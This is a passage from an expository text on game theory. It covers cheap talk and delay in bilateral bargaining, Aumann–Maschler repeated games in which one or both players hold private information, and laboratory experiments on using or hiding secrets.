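The theorem covers every bargaining game, including those in which the two sides talk first. So in the uniform case, talking cannot raise expected gains above 9/64 in equilibrium, but it can affect which equilibrium the traders reach.

*Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) proves that when the seller simply names a price for a single good, cheap talk changes neither side's expected payoff, however many rounds it lasts. In the paper's example, the good is worth $100 to 5% of buyers, $50 to 30% and $10 to the rest, and it costs the seller either $40 or nothing. Without talk, she charges $50 in both cases. The buyer might offer to say "A" if his value is $100 or $10 and "B" if it is $50. If the seller could trust this, she would answer "A" with a price of $100 when her cost is $40 and $10 when it is nothing, and both sides would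 gain on average. But a buyer with a value of $50 would get nothing by saying "B" and expects $24 from saying "A", so he says "A" and the seller learns nothing from the message.

In a double auction, a message can also influence whether the other side makes a serious offer at all. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) uses this idea. In a simple case, each side says whether it is keen to trade before submitting an offer. If both say yes, both offer 0.5. If only the buyer says yes, both offer 0.6, and if only the seller does, both offer 0.4. If neither says yes, neither makes a serious offer. Anyone who would lose at the agreed price also makes no serious offer.

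Buyers with values of at least 0.7 and sellers with costs of at most 0.3 then say they are keen. If a buyer with a value of 0.7 says he is keen, he trades with keen sellers at 0.5 and with some of the other sellers at 0.6, so his expected gain is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.09. If he says he is not keen, he trades only with keen sellers, but at 0.4, so his expected gain is also 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Buyers with higher values care more about getting the good and less about the price, so they truthfully say they are keen, and buyers with lower values truthfully say they are not.

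| Uniform values and costs | Probability of trade | Expected gains |
|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever value exceeds cost | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| Linear equilibrium, no talk | 0.28 | 0.141 |
| Keen or not keen, then a set price | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| Everyone offers 0.5 or stays out | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Talk here improves on the single price but not on the linear equilibrium. *Pre-play communication in two-person sealed-bid double auctions* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1989) studies which trading rules the two sides can sustain by talking without a mediator. They can sustain many, because any price acceptable to both can be an equilibrium of the auction that follows, and the conversation can select the price. The traders could even announce v and c exactly and then both submit (v + c + 0.5)/3 whenever v − c is at least 1/4, which reproduces the linear equilibrium's trades and prices. Honest announcements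 would then be an equilibrium, but only if the traders gave up every smaller gain after both had learned of it.

Cheap talk can help even a seller who sets the price, if the sale has more than one dimension. In another of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, a dealer has one car, which cost her $30 and is either red or blue. Half of the buyers are enthusiasts, who would pay $48 for their favourite colour and $46 for the other. The rest would pay $40 for their favourite and nothing for the other. Without talk, the dealer charges $46. If the buyer first names his favourite colour without knowing which car she has, she charges $40 when it matches and $46 when it doesn't. Her average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's average gain rises from $0.50 to $2. The buyer's honesty is fragile, though, because an enthusiast expects to gain $4 whether he names his true favourite or the other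 colour.

Talk may also benefit only the party who asks the questions. A seller with two goods may earn more, at the buyer's expense, by asking which one he prefers. He can't protect himself by keeping quiet if she treats silence as one of the answers.

### People who talk trade more than the theory allows

In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (2002), Valley, Thompson and colleagues ran the double auction with uniform values and let some pairs communicate beforehand. Those pairs traded more efficiently than any equilibrium allows, and pairs who met face to face did best. In a companion study, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman investigated how communication produces this gain by comparing pairs who talked face to face, pairs who wrote to each other and pairs who could not communicate.

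Valley and colleagues attribute the excess to what they call dyadic strategies, in which the two sides settle on a single price that reflects both their figures. Some pairs tell each other the truth, and McGinn and colleagues stress that one side's disclosure prompts the other's. These pairs trade even when the gains are small, whereas the equilibrium requires them to walk away. A buyer who understated his value to such a partner would usually get a better price, so these results conflict with the assumption that people lie whenever they gain from it.

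Farrell and Rabin took an early version of the findings as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. Saran, in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, shows that even a small share of such people can make bargaining much more efficient. He adds a few traders to the standard model who always reveal their figures and say they are keen to trade. This gives the others a reason to exaggerate less, since a trader who sounds too tough may lose the chance to deal with an honest partner on good terms.

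Possajennikov and Saran tested how far talk can raise efficiency in a setting where full efficiency is theoretically possible. The seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's value was 30 or 90, so every pair could gain from trade except a seller with a cost of 70 and a buyer with a value of 30. In the one fully efficient equilibrium, low-cost sellers and low-value buyers submit 30 and the others submit 70. Subjects did not reach it without talk. Face-to-face conversation raised efficiency, again through mutual disclosure and agreement on one price, but not to 100%, because a noticeable minority misstated their figures and some of those pairs then failed to agree. Talk makes many people honest but not all, which is compatible with the earlier results because those pairs beat a limit well below full efficiency.

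### Waiting as a signal

Most bargainers can make another offer if the first one fails, and they can also refuse to make any offer. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* opens with a 1969 news report about an American general and a North Korean general who sat facing each other for four and a half hours without speaking, each waiting for the other to move.

Waiting can convey information because those with more to gain from a deal lose more by delaying it. If a delay destroys a tenth of a deal's value, a buyer who stands to gain 0.5 loses 0.05 and a buyer who stands to gain 0.1 loses 0.01. Delay therefore satisfies the single-crossing condition that makes education a signal in Spence's model. In Cramton's equilibrium, both sides wait at first, and each becomes more pessimistic as time passes, since an opponent with a lot to gain would already have made an offer.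 When one side eventually makes an offer, the timing reveals that side's valuation. The other side either accepts or waits again before making a counter-offer, which the first side accepts at once.

Suppose the seller has revealed a cost of 0.2 and asked for 0.5, and that offers can follow one another almost immediately. Buyers with values of 0.8 or more accept. A buyer with a lower value v waits until delay has reduced the deal to a fraction (v − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) of its original worth, then offers the midpoint between v and 0.2. If his value is 0.5, he waits until the deal has lost half its worth and offers 0.35, which gives him 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The buyer at 0.8 would not copy him, because he would get 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 instead of the 0.3 he gets by accepting. If the only cost of waiting were interest at 10% a year, the wait would last about seven years, so the model suits disputes in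 which delay is expensive, such as strikes, better than negotiations in which it is not.

Everyone with something to gain eventually trades in this equilibrium, but Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies because losing half the value of a deal by waiting is equivalent to having only half a chance of making it. The traders' secrets cause delays instead of missed deals, and with uniform values their expected gains still cannot exceed 9/64.

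The delay does not come from slow communication either. Admati and Perry (1987) studied the same kind of signal in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* and found that the delay persists even when the minimum time between offers becomes very short. But Cramton's result depends on the assumption that a trader who has made an offer cannot improve it before the other side replies. He also notes that his equilibrium is one of a continuum. A bargainer may hold out for other reasons too, such as to seem stubborn.

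### Longer conversations

Delay conveys only coarse information, but bargainers can convey more by taking turns sending messages. *Dynamic Two-Sided Communication* (Meloso and Copic, 2008) models two sides that both have private information and can both change the current default option. Changing it back takes time, so each message has consequences, and because few messages are available, the two sides must communicate over many rounds. If one side departs from the equilibrium, the other in effect becomes a dictator. Many different systems of communication lead to the same set of outcomes.

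Conversation achieves much more when the speakers can commit to how they reveal information, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does. Suppose both sides know that a seller's cost is 0, and the buyer's value is 2 with probability 0.7 and 1 otherwise. Without communication, the seller charges 2 and loses the buyers who value the good at 1. Now suppose the buyer can commit to a signal that moves the seller's belief in the higher value to 1/2 with probability 0.6 and to 1 with probability 0.4. At 1/2 the seller is indifferent between the two prices and may as well charge 1. The good then always sells, the buyer expects to gain 0.3 instead of nothing, and the seller still earns 1.4 on average.

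When the seller's cost is also private, the buyer's best signal depends on that cost. The seller may therefore want to reveal something first, and the buyer may want to speak before that to influence what the seller reveals. *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (Mao, Paes Leme and Wang, 2021) proved that the two sides either reach fully efficient trade after a finite number of rounds or can always do better with more rounds. If the buyer has only two possible values, two rounds are enough, whatever the seller's costs. With three possible values, they may need at least three rounds. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the paper assumes that traders report the results of their signals truthfully, as when a buyer shows a rival supplier's quote, so none of the gains from trade are needed to induce honesty.

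## When should an informed player use, hide or partly reveal information in a long contest?

A bargain ends when the two sides agree, so a buyer who reveals his value does so only once. In a long contest, a player can use the same secret round after round, but each use helps the opponent work it out. In a single play of Left and Right, knowing the payments was worth 2/15 to Ann. If she and Bob play a thousand rounds with the same payments, she can use her knowledge early and lose the advantage as Bob works out the payments, or she can keep the secret by not using it.

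### The repeated game

In Aumann and Maschler's model, a state, such as A or B, is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, and only Ann learns the result. The state stays the same throughout the game and determines what Bob pays Ann for each pair of actions. In each round, both players choose actions simultaneously and then see each other's choices. Bob pays only at the end, because he could otherwise infer the state from his payments. Ann wants a high average payment per round, and Bob wants a low one.

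Let p be the probability that Bob assigns to state A. If Ann ignores the state when she plays, Bob learns nothing about it from her actions, and the game is equivalent to one played with the average of the two payment tables, weighted by p and 1 − p. The value of this average game is the non-revealing value u(p). To profit from her knowledge, Ann has to act differently in the two states, and Bob then learns something from her actions.

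### Three contests

Renault introduces the theory with three examples in which the states are equally likely. In two of them, which I call the free game and the hiding game, Ann chooses Top or Bottom and Bob chooses Left or Right. The table shows what Bob pays.

| | State A, Left | State A, Right | State B, Left | State B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free game, Top | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Free game, Bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
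| Hiding game, Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiding game, Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the free game, Ann plays Top in state A and Bottom in state B. She always gets 0, the highest payoff in the game. Bob learns the state from her first move but can't use it to lower her payoff. If Ann ignored the state, she would do best to play Top with probability p, and her expected payoff would be u(p) = −p(1 − p) whichever column Bob chose. This curve is 0 at both ends and negative in between, so its concavification, cav u (the smallest concave function that is never below u), is 0 at every belief.

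In the hiding game, Ann can get a positive payoff from Top only in state A and from Bottom only in state B. If she plays the row that can give her a payoff in the true state, she gets 1/2 on average in the first round. Bob then knows the state and plays Right in A and Left in B, so she gets nothing in later rounds. If she ignores the state, she plays Top with probability 1 − p and gets u(p) = p(1 − p) in every round, which is 1/4 at even odds. Because u is concave, cav u = u, and revealing some information would not help her in the long run. For example, splitting Bob's belief from even odds into 1/4 and 3/4 would lower her payoff to 3/16 per round.

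The last example is the M-shaped one, in which Bob has a third column.

| | A, Left | A, Middle | A, Right | B, Left | B, Middle | B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If Bob knows the state, he plays Middle in A and Left in B, and loses nothing. If he learns nothing, he plays Right and loses 0 on average whichever row Ann chooses. But if he gives state A a probability of 3/4 and Ann plays Top, he loses 3 on average with Left and 1 with Middle or Right, so he loses at least 1. He also loses at least 1 on average if he gives A a probability of 1/4 and she plays Bottom.

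Ann therefore uses the split worked out earlier for an even prior. She picks Top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, and then plays the chosen row in every round. The probability Bob gives to state A changes once, to 3/4 or 1/4, and she gets at least 1 on average.

Ann should sometimes settle on Bottom in state A, even though Top pays at least as much there in every column, because Bob's replies can make the two rows pay her the same. After seeing Bottom, he can mix Left and Right equally, which pays her (4 − 2)/2 = 1 in state A. After seeing Top, he can mix Middle and Right equally, which also pays her (0 + 2)/2 = 1. If she started with Bottom and then switched to Top, she would gain only for a few rounds, until Bob adjusted. She has almost nothing to gain in a long game by departing from her lottery, so unlike the prosecutor, she doesn't need to commit to it.

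| Ann's average payment, even odds | One round | Long run, information fully used | Long run, information hidden | Long run, best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free game | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Hiding game | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Splitting game | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ann also does best to hide her information in the original game of Left and Right, because u(p) = 4p/(1 + 4p) is concave when Bob pays 4 or 0 for Left and Left. In a long contest, her average falls from 4/5 to 2/3, the same as she would get if she knew nothing.

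### Why the long-run value is cav u

Let v_T(p) be the value of the game with T rounds. Aumann and Maschler proved that v_T(p) approaches cav u(p) as T grows. They also proved that, for any margin of error, each player has a strategy that secures cav u(p) to within that margin in every sufficiently long game, so neither needs to know in advance when the game will end. The same limit holds if the players discount future payments and become increasingly patient.

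Ann's half of the proof uses the splitting lemma. She picks the beliefs at which the string touches the graph of u, sends one signal that moves Bob's belief to one of them, and then plays her best non-revealing strategy for that belief. She never needs more possible signals than there are states. If she has no other way to signal, she can encode the signal in her moves in the first few rounds, which hardly affect the average payoff of a long game.

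The other half must show that Ann cannot do better. Suppose that Bob knows her strategy, updates his belief after every move, and always plays his best strategy in the average game for his current belief. Ann can then get more than u in a round only if her action depends on the state, which is also what changes his belief. The expected change in Bob's belief in a round, summed over the states, equals the expected distance between Ann's action probabilities in the true state and the average probabilities Bob expects. If M is the largest payment in the tables, her expected gain above u in any round is therefore at most M times the expected change in belief.

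Bob's belief can move only so much in total. Since his current belief is always the average of his possible next ones, the expected squares of the changes add up over the whole game to at most p(1 − p). With a prior of 1/2, this limit is 1/4. One jump to certainty uses all of it, since (1/2)² = 1/4, while changes of 0.05 could go on for at most 100 rounds. Ann can make the changes smaller so that they last longer, but then each one earns her less. Over T rounds the sizes of the changes can add up to something proportional to √T, but not to T, so her extra gain per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Her average of u over Bob's successive beliefs cannot exceed cav u(p) either, because those beliefs average to p. Together these give

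cav u(p) ≤ v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + (M/√T) Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)),

where p_k is the prior probability of state k. With two equally likely states, the sum is 1. In the hiding game, M is 1, so Ann's value is between 1/4 and 1/4 + 1/√T, and after 10,000 rounds she can be at most 0.01 above 1/4.

### Working back from the last round

The bound is loose for short games. With five rounds, it allows the hiding game to be worth up to 0.70, but the true value is 0.307. Exact values come from a recursive formula, which finds the value of a game with T + 1 rounds from the value of one with T:

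v_{T+1}(p) = 1/(T + 1) × max over x, min over y of [G(p, x, y) + T Σ_i λ(i) v_T(q_i)].

Here x is Ann's plan for each state, y is Bob's mixture of columns, and G is the average payment in the current round. Ann plays row i with probability λ(i), and q_i is Bob's belief after he sees it. Only this belief matters from the past, so the players in effect start a new, shorter game from it.

In the last round of the hiding game, Ann has no reason to hide anything. She plays the row that can give her a positive payoff, and Bob chooses the column that is better for him given his belief, so v₁(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Now suppose there are two rounds, the states are equally likely, and Ann plays that row in the first round with probability x, where x is at least 1/2. She gets x/2 in that round. After seeing her row, Bob assigns probability x to the state in which it can give her a positive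 payoff, so she gets 1 − x in the last round. Her total is 1 − x/2, which is largest when x = 1/2, because raising x increases her first-round payoff by only half as much as it lowers her last-round payoff. She should therefore hide her information completely in the first round and use it in the second, for an average payoff of (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 3/8.

With three rounds, she hides her information twice and then uses it, averaging 1/3. With four, she does better by revealing a little in the first round. The three-round game is worth 1/3 at every belief between 3/7 and 4/7, so she loses nothing in the later rounds if Bob's belief stays within that range. She therefore starts by playing the paying row with probability 4/7, which gives her 2/7 in that round instead of 1/4. The four-round value is (2/7 + 1)/4 = 9/28, or about 0.321, compared with 0.3125 if she hid until the last round.

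Renault shows that the value never rises as the game gets longer, since Bob has more time to use what he learns. In the splitting game, the value is 2 with one round and 1, its limit, with two or more.

### How Bob can defend himself without knowing Ann's strategy

Bob can work out his posterior beliefs only if he knows Ann's strategy, and in a real contest he doesn't. He can instead divide the game into blocks of T rounds, play an optimal strategy for the T-round game in each block, and forget everything before the next block starts. Ann then gets at most v_T(p) on average, which is close to cav u(p) if the blocks are long. But Bob has to solve a long game first, and he loses what he learned in earlier blocks.

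Elon Kohlberg found a strategy that avoids both problems by using David Blackwell's theory of approachability, which concerns games whose payoffs are lists of numbers. Bob keeps a running average of what he would have paid Ann per round if the state were A, and another for state B. He can calculate both from the moves, although he doesn't know which one is real. To set a ceiling for each average, he draws a straight line that touches cav u at the prior and never goes below it. The ceilings are the line's heights at the belief that A is certain and at the belief that B is certain. If he keeps both averages at or below their ceilings, he pays no more than cav u(p) on average.

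Blackwell proved that a player can steer the average towards a convex target like this one if, for every mixture of actions the opponent might use in a round, he has some reply that would meet the target. He doesn't need to know which mixture she is using. In the hiding game both ceilings are 1/4. If Ann played Top with probability x, Bob could play Left with probability 1 − x and would pay x(1 − x) on average in either state. This is never more than 1/4, so Bob can steer the average towards the target.

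Over a long contest, Bob can hold Ann's average to about 1/4 in this game with a simple rule. If only the average for state A is above 1/4, he plays Right, because he loses nothing in state A by doing so. If only the average for state B is above 1/4, he plays Left. If both are above 1/4, he plays Left with a probability equal to B's share of the total excess. For example, if the averages are 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B, the excesses are 0.10 and 0.05, so he plays Left with probability 1/3. Each average then tends to fall back towards 1/4. After T rounds, Ann's expected average is at most 2/√T above 1/4, however she has played.

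### What people do with a secret

Jacquemet and Koessler's *Using or Hiding Private Information?* (2013) tested the theory with three games of one to five rounds, described in detail in their 2011 working paper. The hiding game is the one above with payments multiplied by 10. The splitting game multiplies each payment above by 1.5 and adds 3. The third is a revealing game. In state A, Top pays the informed player 6 against the opponent's first column and 4 against the second. In state B, Bottom pays her 4 against the first column and 6 against the second. In each state, the other row always pays 0. She can get 4 even if the opponent knows the state, but only 2.5 by hiding it, so she should always use her information.

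The experiment took place at the University of Strasbourg in June 2007. Each pair of subjects kept the same roles and played one of the games 20 times, four times at each length. They learned the state and the payments only at the end of each contest. There were 33 pairs in the hiding game, 12 in the revealing game and 11 in the splitting game. Jacquemet and Koessler also ran a version of the hiding game in which neither player knew the state, where the predicted payoff is 2.5 at every length.

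| Informed player's average payoff | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | Long-run theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing game, predicted | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| Revealing game, observed | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 4.21 | – |
| Hiding game, predicted | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 | 2.50 |
| Hiding game, observed | 4.62 | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 2.65 | – |
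| Same player uninformed, observed | 2.19 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 2.47 | 2.10 | – |
| Splitting game, predicted | 6.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Splitting game, observed | 5.52 | 5.22 | 4.45 | 4.60 | 4.75 | – |

Payoffs fell as the games got longer, roughly in line with the theory. The working paper concludes that the value of information matches the theory "in most instances". The published abstract says more cautiously that the value "does not always coincide" with the prediction, although its general properties hold. The published wording fits the table better, because informed players earned 0.61 less than predicted in the two-round hiding game and 0.72 more than predicted in the two-round splitting game. Both differences are statistically significant.

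The subjects used their information well. In the revealing game, informed players chose the paying row at least 94% of the time in every round. In the longer splitting games, they chose the better row between 66% and 89% of the time before the last round, close to the theoretical 75%. We can't tell from these percentages whether a player picked a row once and kept to it, as Ann does, or drew a new one each round, which would gradually reveal the state.

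They were much worse at hiding it. In the first round of the two-round hiding game, they should have played the paying row half the time, but they played it 89% of the time. If each of them had played it 89% of the time, an opponent who knew this could have held them to about 2.78, by the same calculation as for Ann. They earned 3.14 because their opponents didn't fully exploit them.

In the five-round game, the informed players chose the paying row 58%, 71%, 74%, 85% and 98% of the time in successive rounds. They revealed less information when the opponent had more rounds left to use it, which kept their losses small. Subjects who didn't know the state chose the paying row between 43% and 57% of the time.

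The opponents assumed that the informed player's moves reflected what she knew. They got an average of 7.8 of the 10 points in the next round when she had mostly played the paying row in earlier rounds, but only 4.0 when she had mostly played the other row. Bluffing therefore misled them, although a bluff earned her nothing in the round in which she made it.

Jacquemet and Koessler began with the possibility that information might hurt a player who cannot ignore it. The concern came from Nick Feltovich's earlier experiments on the two-round hiding game, in which informed players used their information too much and earned surprisingly little. In the five-round game, an informed player who always plays the paying row against an alert opponent gets 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards, an average of 1 per round, while an uninformed player can average 2.5. In the Strasbourg experiment,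 however, informed players earned more than uninformed players at every game length.

Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement‐based vs. Belief‐based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric‐information Games*, compared equilibrium with two kinds of learning model. In reinforcement-based models, players repeat actions that have earned high payoffs, while in belief-based models they estimate from past play what their opponents will do and respond to that. Both predict that behaviour will circle the equilibrium more than approach it. By almost every measure, both described his subjects better than equilibrium did, but neither was clearly better than the other. Wen (2018), in *Voluntary information acquisition in an asymmetric-Information game*, let subjects choose which information to look at in two-stage asymmetric-information games, and their choices fitted belief-based models better.

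People may fail to hide a secret because they don't realise that the opponent will draw conclusions from their moves, or because they realise it but can't resist the immediate gain. *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains* (Lee, 2023) provides evidence against the first explanation. In its two-stage game of hide-and-seek, one player could spy on the other's action and had a reason to pretend he hadn't. A substantial share of the spies failed to pretend, although it cost them money and they predicted their opponents' suspicions largely correctly. They improved only moderately with experience.

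### When the secret goes out of date

The limit on how far Bob's belief can move depends on the state staying the same. Suppose instead that in the hiding game the state switches between rounds with probability 1/3, and that Ann sees the current state before each round. If she always plays the paying row, Bob learns each round's state just after the round ends. He bets that the state won't switch and is wrong a third of the time, so she gets 1/3 per round, which is already more than the 1/4 she gets by hiding.

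She can do better still by using her information selectively. She plays the paying row when Bob thinks the two states equally likely, and also when he gives one state a probability of 2/3 but the other is the true state. When the state he thinks more likely is the true one, she tosses a coin to choose between the rows. If she plays the row for that state, he learns that he was right and starts the next round with a belief of 2/3 again. If she plays the other row, he cannot tell whether the state has switched or she is bluffing, and his belief returns to 1/2.

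Ann gets 1/2 in the rounds that begin with even odds and 1/3 in the others. Two rounds in five begin with even odds, so she averages 0.4. Bob can keep her average from exceeding 0.4 by playing Left with probability 1/10 when he thinks state A is more likely, 1/2 when he thinks the states are equally likely, and 9/10 when he thinks B is more likely.

Between rounds, the chance that the state has switched moves Bob's belief back towards 1/2, so Ann can influence it again. Similarly, Mester's firms kept signalling because their rivals' knowledge of their costs went out of date. If the state switched half the time, Bob could learn nothing about the current state from past moves, and Ann could use her information fully in every round and get 1/2. If it switched very rarely, she would get only slightly more than the 1/4 of the original game.

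### Contests in continuous time

In many contests the players move through space or wait for the right moment instead of repeating the same game. In a homing game, for example, an evader tries to finish as close as possible to a target that only he knows, and a pursuer tries to keep him away from it. Each move towards the target helps the evader but also reveals to the pursuer where he is going. The evader has to decide when to reveal information about the target and how much.

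*Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) computes good strategies for such contests when positions respond linearly to the players' controls and costs are quadratic. It builds on an earlier result that at any moment an informed player never needs to randomise over more actions than there are types. The tree of possible courses of the game therefore needs only one branch per type at each step. With two types and ten time steps, it has 1,024 final branches.

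Ghimire and colleagues' algorithm separates what to reveal from how to move. It starts with some probabilities for how each type will choose among the branches, which determine the opponent's belief at every point of the tree. It then uses standard formulas to compute both players' best controls given those beliefs, working back from the end much as in Aumann and Maschler's recursive formula. Finally, it adjusts the probabilities to improve the informed player's result and repeats the process. On a homing game with ten time steps, it solves the rest of the game about ten times a second, so the informed player can recompute his strategy during play if something pushes him off course. They checked the method on a homing game with a known exact solution and also applied it to a drone that has to land while under attack.

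*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in a Zero-Sum Stopping Game with Asymmetric Foresight* (De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski, 2026) studies a contest in which the only decision is when to stop. Both players watch a number move randomly between 0 and 1 until it reaches either end, and either player can end the game before then. When the game ends, one player pays the other an amount that is larger when the number is higher. Each would rather the other stopped first. The player who pays knows in advance which end the number will reach.

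If she knows that the number will reach 0, she never stops, because waiting will make the payment small. If she knows that it will reach 1, she sometimes stops, but only when the number is at its highest point so far, and she chooses among these moments at random. Each time the number reaches a new high and she doesn't stop, her opponent becomes more convinced that it will end at 0. He then stops sooner, as she wants, because he fears that the number will fall. He stops when it drops below a boundary that depends on how high it has been.

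De Angelis and colleagues show that this foresight is valuable even with simple linear payments, for which the game is trivial when both players have the same information. Bob's beliefs about Ann changed only when she acted, but here the uninformed player also learns by watching the number. The informed player therefore has to shape her opponent's beliefs while he is also getting evidence that she doesn't control.

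## What changes in a long contest when both sides have something to hide?

So far only Ann has had a secret, and Bob could only guard against her use of it. If Bob has one too, both players shape each other's beliefs. How much Ann should reveal then depends on how much Bob will reveal later, and vice versa, so a contest with no fixed end may have no value.

### Two secrets and two beliefs

In Aumann and Maschler's model with secrets on both sides, chance draws two states, k and l, independently. Ann learns k and Bob learns l. The two states together determine what Bob pays Ann for each combination of actions. The other rules are the same as in the previous section.

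Suppose each state is either 1 or 2. Let p be the probability Bob gives to k = 1, and q the probability Ann gives to l = 1. Ann's moves can change p, and Bob's can change q. The non-revealing value u(p, q) is now the value of the average of the four payment tables, weighted by p and q.

Renault reproduces an example by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in which Ann chooses between two rows and Bob among four columns. For each pair of states, the payment is 0 in every column of one of Ann's rows. The table shows what Bob pays Ann in the other row, with negative numbers meaning that Ann pays Bob.

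| k | l | Ann's row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Bottom | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | Bottom | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Top | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | Top | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose all four pairs of states are equally likely and the players meet only once. Bob does best to play column 1 if l = 1 and column 2 if l = 2. Ann then loses 1 if she picks Bottom when the two states match or Top when they differ, and 0 otherwise. She doesn't know whether the states match, so she loses 1/2 on average whatever she does. But Bob's column reveals his state. If they play again, Ann can pick the row that pays 0 in every later round.

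Now suppose neither player uses a secret. Top pays plus or minus the difference between the chances of the last two rows of the table, p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q. Bottom pays plus or minus (1 − p)(1 − q) − pq = 1 − p − q. Bob's four columns contain every combination of signs, so he can make both rows negative. Ann then picks the row that costs her less:

u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |1 − p − q|).

This formula is simpler when written in terms of the players' doubts. Let D be Bob's doubt about Ann's secret, measured by the smaller of p and 1 − p, and let E be her doubt about his, measured by the smaller of q and 1 − q. Both lie between 0 and 1/2, and u = −|D − E|. Ann therefore wants the two players to be equally unsure of each other's secrets, and Bob wants one of them to be much surer than the other. For example, if p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, then D is 0.2, E is 0.3 and Ann loses 0.1 per round.

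### What each player can guarantee

At even odds D and E are both 1/2, and Ann loses nothing if both players stay silent. But if she commits to silence, Bob can reveal his secret, which lowers E to 0, and she loses 1/2 per round. If she reveals her secret instead, D falls to 0, Bob stays silent and she again loses 1/2. Her best plan is to split his belief into 1/4 and 3/4, so that D is 1/4 in either case. E then stays within 1/4 of D whatever Bob does, so she loses at most 1/4 per round.

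Ann can achieve this without knowing Bob's plan. After the split she stops using her secret, so only Bob still has information to use, which reverses the roles of the previous section. By keeping running averages as Bob did against her, she can hold her average at or above the convexification of u in q, written vex u. The splitting lemma then lets her raise this guarantee to the concavification of vex u in p, written cav vex u. At even odds in the example, cav vex u is −1/4.

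Bob can guarantee a loss of no more than 0 by tossing a coin between columns 1 and 2, which always have opposite payoffs. He cannot guarantee anything better, whatever his plan. If Ann knows that he will bring her doubt down to some level E, she can split his belief into E and 1 − E, so that D equals E and she loses nothing. In general, Bob can guarantee vex cav u, which applies the same two operations in the opposite order.

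Aumann and Maschler proved that these are the best guarantees in every game of this kind. Ann's best guarantee is the maxmin, and Bob's is the minmax. The maxmin never exceeds the minmax, and the endless game has a value only when they are equal. In the example they are −1/4 and 0, so the endless game has no value.

### Why the endless game has no value

Whoever fixes a plan for revealing information first is at a disadvantage, because the other side can wait for that information before revealing its own. Suppose Bob knows Ann's strategy. Her strategy determines how far his belief about k will move in response to his moves, and the total movement is limited, as in the previous section. Bob can therefore choose a sequence of moves, unrelated to his own secret, that produces nearly all the movement her strategy allows. After enough rounds, Ann has almost nothing left to reveal, whatever he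 does next. He then reveals as much of his own secret as suits him. Waiting does not lower his average payoff, because a finite number of rounds does not affect the average of an endless game.

Ann can't avoid this by planning to reveal her secret as soon as Bob reveals his. Her strategy can respond only to his moves, and what a move reveals depends on his plan. If she doesn't know his plan, column 3 may mean that l = 1, that l = 2 or nothing at all.

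The argument fails if the game has a fixed length. The time Bob must wait depends on Ann's strategy, and in a game of 1,000 rounds she can withhold some information until the 990th. Every finite game has a value, so neither player has to choose first. Rosenberg and Sorin, in *An Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, point out that these values would not change if someone publicly announced both players' updated beliefs after each round, even though neither player could work out both beliefs alone.

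### Where the values of finite games settle

Mertens and Zamir proved in *The value of two-person zero-sum repeated games with lack of information* (1971) that the values of the finite games still converge as the games get longer. The limit is the only continuous function f that satisfies two equations:

f = vex max(u, f) and f = cav min(u, f).

As before, vex acts on q and cav acts on p. Suppose f is below u at some pair of beliefs, so Ann does worse in the long run than if both players stayed silent. There max(u, f) equals u, and by the first equation its convexification, f, can be lower only if f is linear in q between beliefs on either side. This means Bob gains by splitting Ann's belief. Similarly, by the second equation, Ann gains by splitting Bob's belief where f is above u. Where f equals u, the players can both stay silent.

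Gensbittel and Renault (2012) sketch the proof in *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides*. Suppose Ann knows Bob's strategy and works out both beliefs after each round. If u is at least f at those beliefs, she plays her best non-revealing strategy. If u is below f, she first splits Bob's belief into points where u is at least f, which is possible by the second equation.

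On average, Ann's splits leave f unchanged and Bob's revelations never lower it, because f is convex in q. In each round she falls short of f by at most an amount proportional to the expected change in her belief about l, and the average shortfall approaches zero as the game gets longer. Bob can reply to Ann's strategies in the same way. In a finite game, a player only needs a good enough reply to each of the opponent's strategies, because the value is the same whoever chooses first.

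If Bob has no secret, q never changes and vex has no effect. The first equation then implies that f is at least u, so min(u, f) is u, and the second becomes f = cav u, the result for one informed player.

In another easy case, Ann and Bob play two contests side by side. One is the hiding game, in which Ann knows the state, and the other is its mirror image, in which Bob knows it. Here u(p, q) = p(1 − p) − q(1 − q), which is concave in p and convex in q. The function f = u satisfies both equations, so both players should hide their secrets.

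### The limit in the four-matrix game

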